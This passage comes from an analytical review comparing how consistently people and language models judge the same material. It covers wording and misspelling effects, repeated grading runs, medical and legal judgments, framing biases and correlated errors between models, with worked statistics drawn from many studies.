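In 2023 Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether changes to survey questions shift models' answers in the ways that survey researchers had documented in people. They took questions from the Pew Research Center's panel survey of Americans and made 2,578 pairs of an original question and an altered version. Five kinds of alteration sway people in a known direction: inviting agreement, switching between allowing and forbidding, reversing the answer options, removing a middle option, and adding a "don't know" option. For example, one original asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, and the altered version, which began "Wouldn't you agree", suggested that it was more united. Three other kinds introduced misspellings.

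The nine models were six versions of Meta's Llama 2, an adaptation of it called Solar, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each gave 50 answers to every question. For each kind of alteration, the researchers counted how many answers moved in the direction typical of people, then averaged over the questions. No model matched the human pattern on all five kinds of alteration. Every model's answers also shifted significantly on some misspelled questions. The largest Llama 2 without chat training came closest to people, but misspellings still affected its answers in three of the five sets of questions.

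Developers usually train chatbots further on human ratings of their answers. This training made the Llama 2 models less like people. They reacted less to the changes that sway people and more to misspellings. People with firm opinions are less affected by wording, but in seven of the nine models the size of the shift had no clear relation to the model's confidence, measured by how evenly its original answers were spread.

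The human data in this comparison came from earlier research, not from people who answered the same questions, so the researchers compared the direction of the shifts and not their size. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites this study and a later one as evidence of both similarities and substantial differences between people and models.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Assumptions about how people react to odd instructions can be wrong. In 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick found that models did about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with sensible ones. Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do worse with the bad instructions, and doubted that models used instructions as people do. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Loo and colleagues tested that assumption on crowd workers.

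The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A sensible instruction stated that task. An irrelevant one put an unrelated remark, such as a complaint about grammatical inflections, between the two sentences. A misleading one gave a different task, such as deciding whether the sentences had the same meaning. For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentences for which the two tasks had opposite answers, so each "yes" or "no" showed which task someone had done. The analysis used only each person's first answer, so nobody could learn the task from earlier items.

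People performed well when given irrelevant instructions. After the remark about inflections, 79% of their answers were correct for the underlying task, compared with 67% to 83% for the four models. The models' success with irrelevant instructions is therefore not evidence that they differ from people.

People and most of the models responded differently to misleading instructions. People usually answered the question they were given. Two older models, T0++ and Flan-T5, tended to do the usual task anyway, judging whether the second sentence followed from the first, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall, but not reliably. When the instruction asked whether the sentences had the same meaning, all the human answers fitted that question, but all of GPT-4's fitted the usual task.

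In this case, ignoring wording is a fault, because answers should stay the same only when the meaning does. A model that does the same task whatever the instruction would look perfectly consistent in a test that only rewords instructions.

### Ten people and five models with the same rating instructions

Li and colleagues at the University of Bamberg collected the human data that the survey study lacked. They began with a base instruction, such as a request to rate a text's offensiveness with one of five labels from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", and then changed it in many ways. They expected changes such as synonyms, misspellings or a new order of labels to have little effect on people. They expected larger effects from new labels, added definitions, or a request for an explanation or a confidence score.

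The human study covered two tasks, rating offensiveness and naming emotions, with ten versions of the instructions for each. Ten people labelled each text under each version. Each annotator labelled 20 texts under one version and completed two attention checks. The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B and Falcon3 7B, which the researchers could run on their own machines. Each model labelled each text 100 times under each version.

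For each text, Li and colleagues calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answers to a changed instruction and the answers to the base one. They concluded that models were more sensitive to wording than people, because the standard deviation of the divergences was 0.14 for models and only 0.03 for people. However, the average divergence was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), which seems to show the opposite.

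The human figures were nearly the same whether the change was disruptive or trivial, which suggests that wording did not matter a great deal to people. This result would be expected if most of the divergence came from comparing two small groups of people. The models' figures, however, depended heavily on which part of the instruction changed.

### Whether people were really less sensitive

The researchers also tested whether each change shifted people's answers across all the texts combined by more than chance would explain. The table shows which changes had a statistically significant effect.

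| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| New order of labels | Yes (reversed) | No (shuffled) |
| Different conjunction before the last label | No | No |
| Misspelled labels | No | Yes |
| Labels in capitals | No | No |
| Different labels or scale | Yes (two versions) | Yes |
| Added definitions | Yes | No |
| Request for a confidence score | Yes | No |
| Request for an explanation | Not tested | No |
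| Request to be careful | No | Yes |

Eight of the 18 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Changes to the instructions therefore did affect people, including reversing and misspelling the labels, which the researchers had expected to be harmless. The paper concludes that these two changes affect people less than models. That may be true, since a significant shift can still be small.

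On the other hand, the results may overstate how inconsistent people were. Some of the shifts occurred because moving from five labels to a seven-point scale requires a different answer, which isn't inconsistency. The test also treated all the answers as independent, although each person labelled 20 texts. If several severe raters happened to get the same version, their severity would shift the results for every text they saw and could look like an effect of the wording.

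The contrast between 0.03 and 0.14 is weaker evidence than it seems. Li and colleagues chose most of the changes to cover large, medium and small effects on models, which guaranteed a wide spread in the models' figures but not in people's. The models' spread also appears to include differences between the five models.

The small human samples may also have hidden some of the variation. Suppose a rewording has the same real effect on people and on a model, a divergence of 0.02 with five labels. By the earlier sample-size formula, chance adds about 0.10 for groups of ten people and 0.01 for samples of 100 answers. If we take square roots to get distances, without rescaling them to a maximum of 1, the effect raises the human figure only from 0.32 to 0.35, but the model's from 0.10 to 0.17. People would look steadier than the model even though both were equally sensitive to the rewording. This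 applies only if the published figures are distances, which seems likely because the human average of 0.32 is close to what chance alone would produce on that scale.

Li and colleagues also mention that some annotators may have stopped reading the instruction once they knew the task. This would make people less sensitive to its wording for a reason that has little to do with comprehension.

The experiment is good evidence that people respond to changes of instruction, mostly the same ones that affect models. The main exception was "Be careful with your answer", which affected people much more than models. The experiment does not establish whether people or models are more sensitive overall. The five models it tested were modest by current standards, and the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, was the steadiest.

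### Misspellings and newer model graders

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one of the Bamberg models, Llama 3.1 8B, with newer ones. The misspellings were in the text the models judged, not in the instruction. Each of 3,822 passages answered a question that invited a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. The models had to decide whether the passage pointed to the first person, the second or neither.

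The researchers then added surface noise, meaning typos, informal spellings such as "u" for "you", or missing punctuation and capitals. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed at the noise level they consider realistic. For typos, that level means trying to corrupt 30% of words.

| Model grader | Punctuation | Typos | Informal spelling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
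| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

Under a single type of noise, the two strongest graders changed at most about 2% of their verdicts. Even that figure may overstate GPT-5.4's sensitivity to noise, because some of its changes may be run-to-run variation. The researchers removed random sampling from the three models they ran themselves but do not report doing so for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also changed its verdicts at nearly the same rate under each type of noise, which is consistent with run-to-run variation.

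The weaker graders' errors also tended to go in one direction. Typos led Llama 3.1 to change 240 verdicts from "neither" to one of the two people, and only 2 the other way. This is a bias, so averaging over many passages would not remove it. GPT-5.4 changed 30 verdicts in one direction and 24 in the other.

Ryu and colleagues did not give the passages to people, so we don't know whether human readers would have changed more or fewer than 2% of their verdicts. Their results show that we should not apply findings about misspellings from Llama 3.1 8B to current models.

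### Paraphrased instructions

Judges that are unaffected by typos may still be affected by paraphrase. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest newer equivalent of the Bamberg experiment. Researchers at Upwork, a freelance marketplace, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, five versions of the instructions for rating dialogues, answers and other texts. Ten experienced freelancers used the same versions to rate 650 items, with at least three people rating each item.

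The main measure was Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of judgments. It was 0.80 for people. For models, it was 0.89 when each received the same prompt five times at a temperature close to zero. Across the five versions, the models' kappa was much lower, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as 0.24 in the text and as an average of 0.40 in the results table.

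Both figures are far below the human one, even though the comparison favours the models. The human figure includes ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of wording, while the researchers compared each model only with itself.

But the gap may be smaller than it looks. Kappa can be negative, and the paper says it normalised the human figures to a range of 0 to 1. If it mapped the full range from −1 to 1 onto that scale, the human 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60. The paraphrases also may not have been fully equivalent. When annotators rated whether pairs of instructions asked for the same task, the average score was 76 out of 100.

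The average also hides large differences between tasks. Kimi K2.5 had a kappa of 0.90 when it judged whether answers were faithful to the evidence, but 0.15 when it judged whether a conversational reply was understandable. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) likewise found that models were most sensitive to equivalent prompts in interpretive tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models' labels generally varied more between prompts on texts that human coders disagreed about. The fingerprint examiners were also inconsistent mainly in borderline cases. Much of the models' sensitivity to wording may therefore occur where people are also unsure of the right label.

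The kind of paraphrase also matters. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), replacing words with synonyms moved a model's labels by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Versions with restructured clauses differed from the other wordings by 8 to 28 points. Testing only synonyms could easily make a model seem robust.

Subasic and colleagues argue that newer models have the same problem, but their evidence is weak. They measured how well GPT-5.1's scores agreed with GPT-4o's, which does not show whether GPT-5.1's scores change when the instruction changes. The test of Claude Opus 4.7 described at the start is more informative because it compared the model's ratings under repeated and reworded instructions, but it had no human group. No published study appears to have given the same paraphrased rating instructions to both the strongest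 current models and a matched group of people.

### Moral dilemmas and risky choices

Other studies compare models with people on decisions instead of labels. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reworded moral dilemmas so that the same action corresponded to "yes" in one version and "no" in another. PsyPost reports that people's answers stayed relatively stable across logically equivalent versions, but most of the models tended to answer "no" whichever action it stood for. In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang (2026) attributes this tendency to the form of the question, not to a change in moral judgment. If that is right, asking each question both ways would expose much of the problem.

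The results on framing are more mixed. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which students and six models chose between a safe option and a gamble. The descriptions mentioned either gains or losses, as in the disease problem, and participants could open cards with more information before choosing. The share of safe choices differed between the two descriptions by 28 to 66 percentage points for two of the models, and by 19 points for students who had opened at most one card.

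Students who opened more cards showed no clear framing effect. The information may not be the reason, because students chose how many cards to open and the more careful ones may have opened more. Each topic also appeared with only one wording, so differences between topics may have affected the student results. The paper cites other research in which framing had little effect on models that reason before answering. The effect may therefore be much larger in some models than in people, and almost absent in others.

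A framing effect in a model can also survive paraphrase. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on descriptions of risk and found the same average shift between gain and loss wording (0.363) with fixed templates as with conversational rewrites. The shift was larger than the differences between repeated answers to the same prompt. These models were consistently biased by how the outcome was described, rather than responding erratically to small changes in the sentence.

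Some other tendencies are stable under paraphrase. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 rewritten prompts and found no statistically reliable shift in the overall behaviour of four models. Two other models had checked that each rewrite kept its meaning. The study measured how often the four models made a certain kind of choice, so changes in individual decisions could have cancelled out.

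## People and models judging the same case repeatedly

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often models repeat their judgments of the same case and compare the result with a human figure. The human figure usually comes from different people, so these studies compare a model's occasion noise with people's system noise, which makes the model look more consistent relative to people than it is.

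### Fifty verdicts on the same pair of answers

Developers often have a model grader compare two answers to a question and pick the better one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 29 pairs of answers about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. Each model compared every pair 50 times at a temperature of 1, the default. It also scored each answer separately 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10.

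On average, 86% of a model's verdicts on a pair matched its most common verdict for that pair. As with the fingerprint examiners, most of the inconsistency came from a subset of the cases. On 14 of the pairs, only 3% of verdicts differed from the most common one, compared with 24% on the other 15. In the worst case, a reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict in only 44% of its runs.

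Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the share of minority verdicts from 13% to 3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 14% to 8% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining minority verdicts to small variations in how the provider's computers process requests. However, the main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, which may explain some of the changed verdicts.

Scores for the same answer varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. This variation made up 45% of the variance in scores, and the estimated reliability was only 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The variation mattered this much because nearly all the answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so they differed little in quality. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers on purpose, as a stress test. The same graders would probably have higher estimated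 reliability on answers of mixed quality.

Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote slowly improved agreement with the verdict of all 50 runs. A single run matched that verdict 87% of the time, three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. On the 15 unstable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 runs.

### Which human figure belongs beside which model figure

Yagubyan compares the 86% with two human figures from earlier papers: 81% for people who compared answers in MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and 66% for Chatbot Arena, a platform where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Yagubyan concludes that a model's consistency with itself is comparable to human agreement in some settings.

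But both human figures measure agreement between different people, so they should be compared with agreement between the two models. The models' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 pairs, or 76% (a kappa of 0.51). That is lower than the agreement between people in one earlier study and higher than in the other. The 86% should be compared with studies in which one person judges the same case twice, such as the retest of fingerprint examiners.

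Even the 76% slightly favors the models in a comparison with people, because each model verdict rests on 50 runs, while a person normally votes once. We can estimate agreement between single runs by treating the 14 stable pairs as equally stable and the other 15 as equally unstable, ignoring ties, and assuming that the models' majority verdicts differed only on unstable pairs. Two runs of the same model would then agree about 79% of the time, and single runs of the two different models about 72%. None of these figures shows whether people or models agree more, because the people in the earlier studies judged different answers, which may have been easier or harder to tell apart.

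The same mismatch appears in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), in which Ochieng, Ali and colleagues asked 19 people from five African communities to read illustrated AI-generated stories about living with diabetes. The readers marked passages that felt connected or unconnected to their culture and assigned each to a category, such as food or forms of address. Five models also judged the stories.

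Ochieng and colleagues tested a model judge's consistency by running it three times in the same configuration. The passages it marked in different runs overlapped by 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its categories agreed by 0.88, compared with 0.42 and 0.67 for pairs of people. They describe the model's self-consistency as well above human agreement, which is correct but unsurprising, since two people from the same community can notice different things in a story. The paper does not report results from asking the same people to mark the stories again, which would be needed to show that the model was less noisy. It also does not report how much the passages marked by the five models overlapped with one another, which would be a fair comparison with the human figures.

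### Repeated grading of student work

Models have repeated their grades very closely in some studies and hardly at all in others. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models score 122 short summaries that medical students wrote about virtual patients. Each model scored every summary five times under each of four prompt styles, at a temperature of zero. Reliability across the runs was at least 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 and at least 0.92 for GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

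The smallest model, Mistral 7B, had a reliability of at least 0.88 but a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.32 to 0.52, so the same runs can look consistent or inconsistent depending on the measure.

The models' scores matched those of human experts less well. With the most helpful prompt, which included scored examples and the reasons for the scores, Mistral Large matched 77% of the experts' scores, Claude 71%, GPT-4o 67% and Mistral 7B 60%. Claude was the most consistent model but not the closest to the experts. The reference scores came from two experts who rated the summaries separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed. Their consensus is a useful standard for accuracy, but it can't show whether either expert would have given the same scores on another day.

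For *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and three other models each grade 67 Italian psychology essays three times. Consistency was low, with a median Kendall's W below 0.30. Kendall's W measures how closely several rankings match, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

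This is even lower than it sounds. For three rankings, the average correlation between them is

(3*W* − 1) / 2

so a W of 0.30 corresponds to a correlation of −0.05. If the researchers calculated W over the three runs in the usual way, a typical model's ranking of the essays in one run had no relation to its ranking in the next. One possible explanation is tied marks. Unless the calculation corrects for ties, a model that gives most essays the same mark will have a low W even if it repeats every mark exactly. The result is a warning against assuming that models always grade consistently, but it would need the individual marks to interpret.

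### Experts and models on the same medical cases

Some medical studies have experts and models judge the same cases, which makes comparing them fairer. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians and models rated how chatbots handled conversations involving suicide risk. Chance-corrected agreement among the clinicians was about 0.77, and it was 0.76 when the researchers added GPT-4o as another rater. GPT-4o therefore disagreed with the clinicians about as much as they disagreed with one another.

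Clinicians agreed less about cardiovascular risk. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three risk classes, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.44. Individual clinicians' agreement with the reference answers ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.15 to 0.93, with a pooled value of 0.52. Five of 11 models matched or exceeded the pooled value. Several models placed a patient two classes away from the correct one, which no clinician did. A patient might reasonably consider an occasional error of this size worse than frequent one-class errors.

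Models can also share a tendency to score higher than experts. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), four models gave systematically higher scores than three people trained in psychiatry when both groups rated replies to 1,000 requests for emotional support. The models' scores tracked the experts' well on qualities such as guidance, less precisely on empathy, and unreliably on safety and relevance. The researchers wanted to compare the systems that wrote the replies, so they averaged the scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating reliability. Averaging cancels much of the disagreement about individual replies, so good reliability in this study doesn't mean that a model and an expert would agree about any particular reply.

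Experts and models may also share an inconsistency that repeating a case would not reveal. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), both assessed the same people with neurodevelopmental disorders. Neither group's decisions about granting disability benefits were significantly related to how well it thought each person could function.

### Experts and models on the same legal cases

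Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal's four versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. According to the Washington Post, legally irrelevant factors swayed the judges more easily than the model (quoted in University of Chicago Law School, *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*).

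An experiment like this measures how far a change in the facts shifts decisions on average, not how often a court judge or a model would repeat a decision on the same facts. GPT-4o's resistance to irrelevant facts also doesn't prove that it judged better. Posner and Saran, in a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, argue that court judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They also point out that GPT-4o decided much as law students had, and that few people would prefer students to experienced judges.

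According to Harvard Law School, the researcher Carissa Chen used more than 800,000 queries to ask 16 commercial models 100 questions about the historical meaning of legal texts, and found that their answers were inconsistent over time. She argued that a person asked whether a tomato is a vegetable would probably give the same answer six months later.

That is plausible for tomatoes, but the comparison needs people who answer the same legal questions twice. Disputed legal meanings are more like the difficult fingerprint comparisons, where examiners often changed their minds. A model's answers may also change over several months for a different reason than they change between two runs on the same afternoon, because a company can replace or update the model it sells under the same name.

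### Why a steady grader can be wrong

Repeating a judgment reveals only occasion noise, not bias or the errors a judge makes every time a particular case comes up. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 models that grade essays, accordingly defines its measure of repeatability as "consistency, not correctness".

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a model can usually give an answer the same score each time and still agree poorly with people. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, three times each. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, an old and very weak model. LLaMA gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen to 92.3%. Nine people also scored the answers, and their average scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with LLaMA's scores and 0.34 with Qwen's. On mathematics,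 LLaMA's correlation was 0.03, so its scores were almost useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

LLaMA also scored the answers an average of 23 points higher than people did. Its average absolute error against their scores was 27.7 points, so its mean squared error was at least 27.7², or about 767. The bias alone contributed 23², or about 530. Only about eight of the 300 answers received different scores in different runs. Even if those scores had varied as widely as the reported figures allow, run-to-run variation would have added at most about 2% to the squared error. Averaging repeated runs would therefore have barely reduced the error. Tiwari doesn't state the temperature, so the high repeatability may partly reflect a setting close to zero.

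A grader can become more consistent by becoming less useful. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) had two of Anthropic's models score 89 passages of machine-written text five times each, on scales from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 5's scores for the same passage had a typical spread of 0.27 points, compared with 0.71 for Claude Opus 5. But Sonnet gave almost every passage a zero on the scale for connecting distant ideas. A grader that gives everything the same score is perfectly repeatable when measured by spread, but would look completely unreliable under Kendall's W without a correction for ties.

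The African stories show the same problem with stronger models. Readers from the Xichangana community in Mozambique gave their stories an average of 24.5 out of 100. All five models, including GPT-5.5, scored those stories 36 to 45 points higher, even though each model's score was an average of three runs. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't fix this, because two of the models scored the Kikuyu stories about 15 points too low. On the AmaXhosa stories, agreement between runs on the judge's categories was 0.91, the second-highest of any community, yet none of the five models' scores had a statistically reliable correlation with the readers' scores.

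Human scores are an imperfect standard for accuracy, but a model that disagrees with them doesn't become more trustworthy by repeating itself.

### Comparing models and people on each kind of noise

The table sorts the results of four studies by what they measure. "None" means that the study gives no such figure.

| Study | Judgment | One model, repeated | Different models | One person, repeated | Different people |
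|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | Better of two answers | 86% match the majority | 76% agree | None | 81% and 66% agree, from other studies |
| Ochieng and colleagues | Category of a passage | 0.88 | None | None | 0.67 |
| Tiwari | Score from 0 to 100 | 97% and 92% identical | Correlation of 0.53 | None | Correlation of 0.97 |
| Ono Filho | Surprise, from 0 to 10 | 91% identical | Correlations of 0.85 and 0.75 | None | Correlations of 0.25 to 0.71 |

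Level noise was larger among models than among people in Tiwari's study, the only one of the four that allows a direct comparison. LLaMA's average score was 13.5 points above Qwen's. The nine people's levels hardly differed, since their agreement was almost the same whether measured by a statistic that counts differences in level or by a correlation, which ignores them. But their average correlation of 0.97 is strangely high. The pathologists described earlier had a correlation of only 0.61 with their own previous ratings, so these nine people may not be typical. The models in the African study also differed in level, by as much as 16 points on the AmaXhosa stories, but the paper gives no separate figure for how much its readers differed in level.

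Whether models or people show more pattern noise, meaning disagreement about particular cases, seems to depend on the task and on which models are compared. In Tiwari's study, the two models agreed much less than the people did on how to rank the answers. In Ono Filho's study, Opus 5 and Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, agreed more closely than three human readers did when ranking passages by surprise. This comparison favours the models, because each model's score was the median of five judgments and each reader gave only one. The models and readers also judged different samples of passages. GPT-4o's ratings of suicide risk agreed with clinicians' ratings about as well as another clinician's would.

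At a temperature of zero, models usually showed less occasion noise than the experts in the repeat studies. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost perfectly repeatable, while pathologists repeated between 53% and 92% of their diagnoses, depending on the diagnosis. This advantage can disappear at a temperature of 1. By the rough calculation above, a model's verdict in Yagubyan's study would differ from its own earlier verdict 21% of the time and from the other model's verdict 28% of the time. Occasion noise would then make up about three quarters of squared system noise, similar to the 70% for fingerprint examiners on prints from different fingers.

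These comparisons of occasion noise all use people and models that did different tasks. None of the four studies reports repeated judgments by the same person, so none can show whether a model is more consistent than the people who judged the same material.

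## How machine inconsistency differs in kind from human noise

A person and a model may change their answers equally often, but for different reasons and with different consequences. Counting changed answers would then miss part of what matters to the people affected.

### What makes an answer change

People's judgments may vary with mood, tiredness and memory, although the best evidence described earlier was for a smaller influence, the case a judge had just decided. A model in a new session has no mood or previous case to affect its answers. They vary instead with random sampling, small differences in how the provider processes requests, and the wording of the prompt.

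Users can see few of these causes. They normally don't know a chatbot's temperature or how the provider is processing their request. They know their own wording, but not which details of it affect the answer.

The amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers is another sign of instability that users may not see. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times each. On a set of science questions, they compared runs that had more reasoning than usual for the question with runs that had less. Errors were considerably less consistent in the longer runs, though accuracy was about the same. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since something else about a run could make it both long and erratic.

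The causes of human noise are often hidden. An asylum applicant doesn't know how the judge decided the previous case, and the judge may not notice its influence. Causes are easier to find in models because a tester can resend a prompt, set the temperature to zero or change a single word, while nobody can restore a judge's earlier state of mind to repeat a decision.

### What the spread of answers represents

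"Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike has little ability, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he has a lot. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people to rate the ability of the person in sentences like these on a scale from 1 to 5. They also gave 60 such sentences to Llama 3.3 70B, running each one 20 times at temperature 1 under each of four layouts of the scale. The model gave the top rating in all 2,400 runs of the sentences with "only". People's ratings of those sentences averaged 4.31 and varied much more.

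The model's ratings of a subset of the sentences stayed highly stable even at a temperature of 2. Temperature only reshapes the probabilities a model already assigns. If a model gives one rating a probability of 99.99% and another 0.01% at a temperature of 1, doubling the temperature raises the second to only about 1%.

Brousse and Radpour conclude that runs of one model vary around a single fixed judgment, whereas variation between people reflects real differences in interpretation. Their data support the claim about the model, though they tested only one, from 2024. The claim about people is partly an assumption, because the study reports no repeated ratings by the same person. Some of the human spread may therefore be occasion noise or carelessness.

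Experiments on business decisions also found less variation in models than in people. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) used an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's minimum price, whichever is greater. Acting as sellers, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude set a minimum price between 0 and 100 in each of 60 rounds. The researchers ran 40 sellers per model, giving each the age, gender and other details of a human participant in an earlier experiment.

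The standard deviation of the prices was 23 for people and between 8 and 12 for the models. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the models' price sequences correlated above 0.99 with the earlier ones, and changing the temperature made little difference. In a second task, sellers decided how many newspapers to order before knowing demand. The models' orders stayed close to the most profitable quantity, while people's orders varied widely.

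The human spread in the auction was not all noise, because it combined differences between people and changes from round to round with deliberate responses to the number of bidders. The variation also cost people little, since their average profit per round was 32.8, compared with 33.0 to 34.5 for the models.

Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of this research, claims that models overreact to small changes that people barely notice. The published experiments give little support for that. Telling models to seek or avoid risk did change their decisions, but Feng and colleagues collected no new human data, so no person received the same instructions. People and models did both face changes in the number of bidders, but neither people nor GPT-4o were consistently more sensitive to them. GPT-4o's average price jumped from 2 with one bidder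 to more than 20 with four, then levelled off, while people's prices kept rising to nearly 40 with ten bidders.

### Missing human variety

The lack of variety matters most when researchers use models in place of human participants. Feng and colleagues tried to restore variety by showing each model 30 rounds of a real person's decisions and asking it to continue in the same way. This halved the average distance between each model's distribution of prices and that person's, but the models' prices still varied less than people's.

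Training chatbots to be helpful may be part of the cause. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, models trained only to predict the next word predicted people's answers better than the assistants developed from them in all three model families. The assistants also did worse when scored only on how often they predicted the right answer, so the narrower spread of their answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

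Adding a participant's age, nationality and other details to the prompt made almost no difference. But a model trained further on some of the experimental data predicted people much better, even on new tasks, so training can improve how well language models imitate people.

Different models can also give similar answers to questions that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each answered a set of such questions 50 times. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from one model.

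Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original paper used answers to unrelated questions as its baseline, which makes any two answers to the same question look similar. Some similarity remained under a stricter baseline, but changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to settle whether the effect is real.

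A narrow spread of answers is a fault in a simulated survey but can be an advantage in a grader, since students with the same answer should get the same mark. But when a text has two defensible readings, the model will always choose the same one, and repeating the run will not reveal the other.

### Why shared errors limit averaging

Millions of people can use the same model, so a mistake it makes consistently reaches everyone who asks it a similar question. A second opinion from the same model is also less useful than one from another person. In the fingerprint study, a different examiner would probably have repeated fewer of the wrong exclusions than the original examiner did, whereas a model given the same prompt again at a temperature of zero would repeat nearly all its errors.

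The value of further opinions depends on how closely errors are correlated. Suppose each of *n* judges makes errors with a variance of σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The table gives the result as a multiple of σ².

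| Number of judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 are about as good as 3.6 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.6 are about as good as 1.6. The variance of the average never falls below ρσ², however many judges there are. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the judges share, which averaging does not reduce.

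People also share biases, such as the framing effect in the disease problem. Asking more people would give a more precise estimate of that effect but would not reduce it.

When a model's errors vary between runs, averaging its answers over several runs is much cheaper than hiring more experts. Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varied from run to run, and found that combining runs reduced the varying share. That share was larger on questions that required longer reasoning, so averaging should help most there. Some of the variation in their multiple-choice tests came from changing the worked examples in the prompt, so it may help to average over prompts as well as runs.

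For repeated runs of one model, ρ is the share of the error variance that stays the same from run to run. It must have been close to 1 for the more repeatable of the two graders in Tiwari's study.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using several models helps only if their errors differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of results, from 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

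Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Mistakes in the answer key may be part of the reason. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will appear to make the same error, and accurate models will do this most often. The 60% also can't go straight into the formula, because agreement on wrong answers is not the same quantity as ρ.

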